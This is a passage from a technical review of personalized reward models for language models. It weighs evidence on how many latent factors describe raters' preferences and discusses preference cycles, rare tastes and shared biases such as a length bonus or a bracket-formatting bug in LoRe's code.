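Eldagla and colleagues tested directions fitted to individual raters on held-out choices from PRISM and Community Alignment. A direction fitted to one rater predicted that rater's choices no better than a direction fitted to another rater. On Community Alignment, setting all the raters' deviations to zero changed accuracy by less than 0.1 points. The result was the same without a penalty on the deviations, and among the 37 raters with at least 250 pairs each. For new raters, adapting to 5 labels lowered accuracy by 1.2 points and adapting to 50 lowered it by 0.5, though both drops are within about 1.5 standard deviations of zero.

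Eldagla and colleagues' method can find individual tastes when those tastes are strong. When they planted a preference in PRISM's difference vectors that pointed in opposite directions for two groups of raters, accuracy rose from 54% to 83% with 15 pairs per rater. However, even the weaker of the planted preferences they report was half as long as a typical difference vector, so it would account for about a fifth of the vector's squared length once added. A real taste could be much weaker, which they acknowledge they can't rule out.

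Movva and colleagues did find that raters in Community Alignment differ in how much they like lists. They estimated one number per rater for a feature they had already identified, which takes far fewer labels than estimating each rater's position on eight unnamed factors. Individual tastes in these data therefore seem to be real but small, and a general factor model can miss them.

These accuracies concern existing responses, but Shenfeld and colleagues also tested whether PReF can help produce responses that people prefer. They recruited 28 graduate students and postdoctoral researchers, estimated each person's weights from 15 choices, and compared personalized answers with GPT-4o's default ones. The personalized answers won 67% of the time, with a 95% interval of 57% to 77%. But each was a revision of the default answer, selected from a large pool, and the study didn't test revisions selected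 with the group's average weights, which might also have won. In a similar test, Lee and colleagues used GPT-5.1 as the judge and gave it each rater's profile. VRF did best, but this test measures agreement with GPT-5.1's interpretation of the profile.

### Whether the rank was found or built in

The best evidence for a specific low rank comes from PReF's PRISM experiment. Accuracy improved little beyond six factors, and the singular values of the label table also had an elbow at about six. Shenfeld and colleagues suggest using this elbow to choose the number of factors.

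These labels, however, came from GPT-4o rather than people. Real PRISM raters don't label the same pairs, so Shenfeld and colleagues had GPT-4o play 1,500 participants based on their profiles, with 50 of them judging each pair. A profile includes demographics, stated values and eight ratings of qualities such as creativity and factuality. Six factors may describe how GPT-4o turns such profiles into choices. Only about 3% of the table's entries were filled, and weak factors can't be distinguished from noise when data are scarce. The accuracy curve is also based on 40 labels from each new rater, and more labels might have supported more factors.

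In PReF's other dataset, each simulated rater has two traits, drawn from seven pairs of opposites such as formal and informal. PersonalLLM's simulated raters are weighted averages of ten reward models, with non-negative weights that sum to one. LoRe fits exactly this formula, which limits the rank to ten. VRF did best on PersonalLLM with 8 factors, among options of 4, 8, 12, 16 and 20. This shows that VRF can recover roughly what the simulation contains.

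The TL;DR experiments used real people, but only 20 for training, so the rank couldn't exceed 20 however much their preferences varied. On PRISM, VRF's accuracy peaked at 12 factors, but new raters had fewer than ten labels each, and PRISM raters often score similar items inconsistently. With so few noisy labels per person, extra factors would improve accuracy little even if people's preferences differed in many more ways.

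A small base model could also limit the rank, since the factors can't represent a preference for a feature the model doesn't detect. Lee and colleagues tried base models from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters on PRISM, and overall accuracy rose by only 0.7 points. They kept the other settings the same, so the experiment doesn't show whether the larger model would have benefited from more factors.

Accuracy can also level off well before the number of factors reaches the true number of tastes. Eldagla and colleagues built 60 simulated raters from ten concepts. One factor with signed weights reached 89% accuracy, and the curve was flat by four factors, partly because the concepts overlapped. Accuracy depends mainly on the few directions that decide most choices, so raters could still differ on further factors that change few predictions.

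On real Community Alignment data, the same method with any number of factors from 1 to 20 was about three points more accurate than the pretrained reward model. Since the individual deviations added nothing, these results would fit a rater matrix of rank 1, where raters share one reward and their differences are too small for the method to use. If so, low rank holds almost trivially, and a factor model has little to recover.

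Low rank didn't prevent overfitting either. On Community Alignment, LoRe reached 99.5% accuracy on its training pairs and 61% on held-out pairs, while Reward Basis Decomposition reached 72.5% and 67%. With eight factors, the matrix A alone has 32,768 entries, more than the roughly 27,000 training pairs. The rank limits how raters can differ, but each shared reward can still memorize labels, including flipped ones.

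### When a group's preferences go in circles

Raters who are each consistent can produce inconsistent labels as a group. Suppose one third of raters rank three responses A, B, C, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B. Then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with two thirds of the votes. No single reward can reproduce this cycle, because the reward gaps A − B, B − C and C − A must add up to zero, while the log-odds of the votes are log 2 for each pair and add up to 2.08.

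Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, connect such cycles to the reward model's embedding, the list of numbers it uses to represent a response. They split the excess loss, which is the loss beyond what perfect knowledge of the group's preferences would give, into embedding loss and agreement cost. Embedding loss arises when the embedding doesn't distinguish between different responses, and agreement cost arises when no single reward fits the preferences it does distinguish. A richer embedding reduces the embedding loss but can expose more cycles. In experiments on simulated data, joke ratings and sushi rankings, total excess loss was often lowest at an intermediate number of dimensions.

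I don't think this is an argument for compressing preference data to a low rank. Suppose a coarse embedding doesn't distinguish A from C in the cycle above. The best reward gives all three responses the same score, and the excess loss is 0.057 for each pair of different responses, all of it embedding loss. A richer embedding separates the three responses, but the best reward still scores them equally. The excess loss is still 0.057, but all of it is now agreement cost instead of embedding loss.

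If a richer embedding keeps every distinction a coarser one makes, a reward model can ignore the extra detail, so the lowest achievable loss can't rise. The higher totals that Dong and colleagues observed at large dimensions must therefore come from how they fitted or restricted the reward, such as incomplete training. That can be a good practical reason to use fewer dimensions, but cycles don't require it. These dimensions also describe responses, so the result is not evidence about how many factors describe the raters.

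Modeling the raters separately resolves the cycle. If the three groups have rewards of (1, 0, −1), (−1, 1, 0) and (0, −1, 1) for A, B and C, every group's ranking is correct and the table has rank 2. LoRe would need three factors, because its weights must add up to one. With two factors, as in the example of Ana, Ben and Chloe, raters differ only in one weight, and the majority always agrees with the rater whose weight is in the middle. Majority preferences then can't form a cycle unless some raters make random errors.

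### Rare tastes and shared habits

To separate noise from the intended signal, a factor model would have to keep real tastes and discard errors. But it keeps patterns according to how many raters share them and how strongly, whether or not they are errors.

Suppose there are 1,000 raters and 1,000 pairs, and some raters share a taste that shifts their answers by as much as the random noise does. If everyone labeled every pair, the theory of weak signals in large tables implies that an SVD could detect the taste even if only two raters shared it. If each rater labeled only 15 random pairs, about 67 raters would have to share it. The SVD would then miss a taste shared by 20 raters, or 2% of them, even if each of them answered with perfect consistency. Models that use the text of the responses can detect smaller groups, because answers on one pair are evidence about similar pairs, but they would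 still miss tastes that are rare enough.

When the model discards the taste, it predicts those 20 people's choices from the tastes of others, so their own labels look like mistakes. A method that estimates reliability from agreement would give these people less weight for the same reason.

By contrast, if every rater adds the same bonus for length, LoRe can fit this habit without another factor by adding the bonus to each of its shared rewards. Because the weights sum to one, every rater's reward then rises by exactly the bonus. Neither the number of factors nor the accuracy on held-out labels reveals the shared habit. In Reward Basis Decomposition, the bonus would go into the shared part. On Community Alignment, that part leans slightly toward helpfulness, but also slightly toward confidence and formatting. The measured size of these leanings depends on which language model wrote the texts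 that define each concept.

If raters have the habit to different degrees, it can add its own factor. Someone would still have to find that factor to remove it, and the factors aren't unique. Ben's reward, 0.6 × accuracy + 0.4 × detail, equals 0.2 × accuracy + 0.4 × (accuracy + detail). A model whose weights don't have to sum to one could learn the factors "accuracy" and "accuracy plus detail" and make the same predictions as a model with the factors "accuracy" and "detail". Deleting the second factor to remove a bias toward detail would then also remove two thirds of Ben's preference for accuracy.

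A formatting bug in LoRe's code put brackets around rejected responses. The brackets had nothing to do with quality but predicted every label for every rater, so the bug accidentally tested how the model handles an unintended pattern shared by all raters. Eldagla and colleagues report that all of LoRe's factors converged on the one direction that encoded the brackets.
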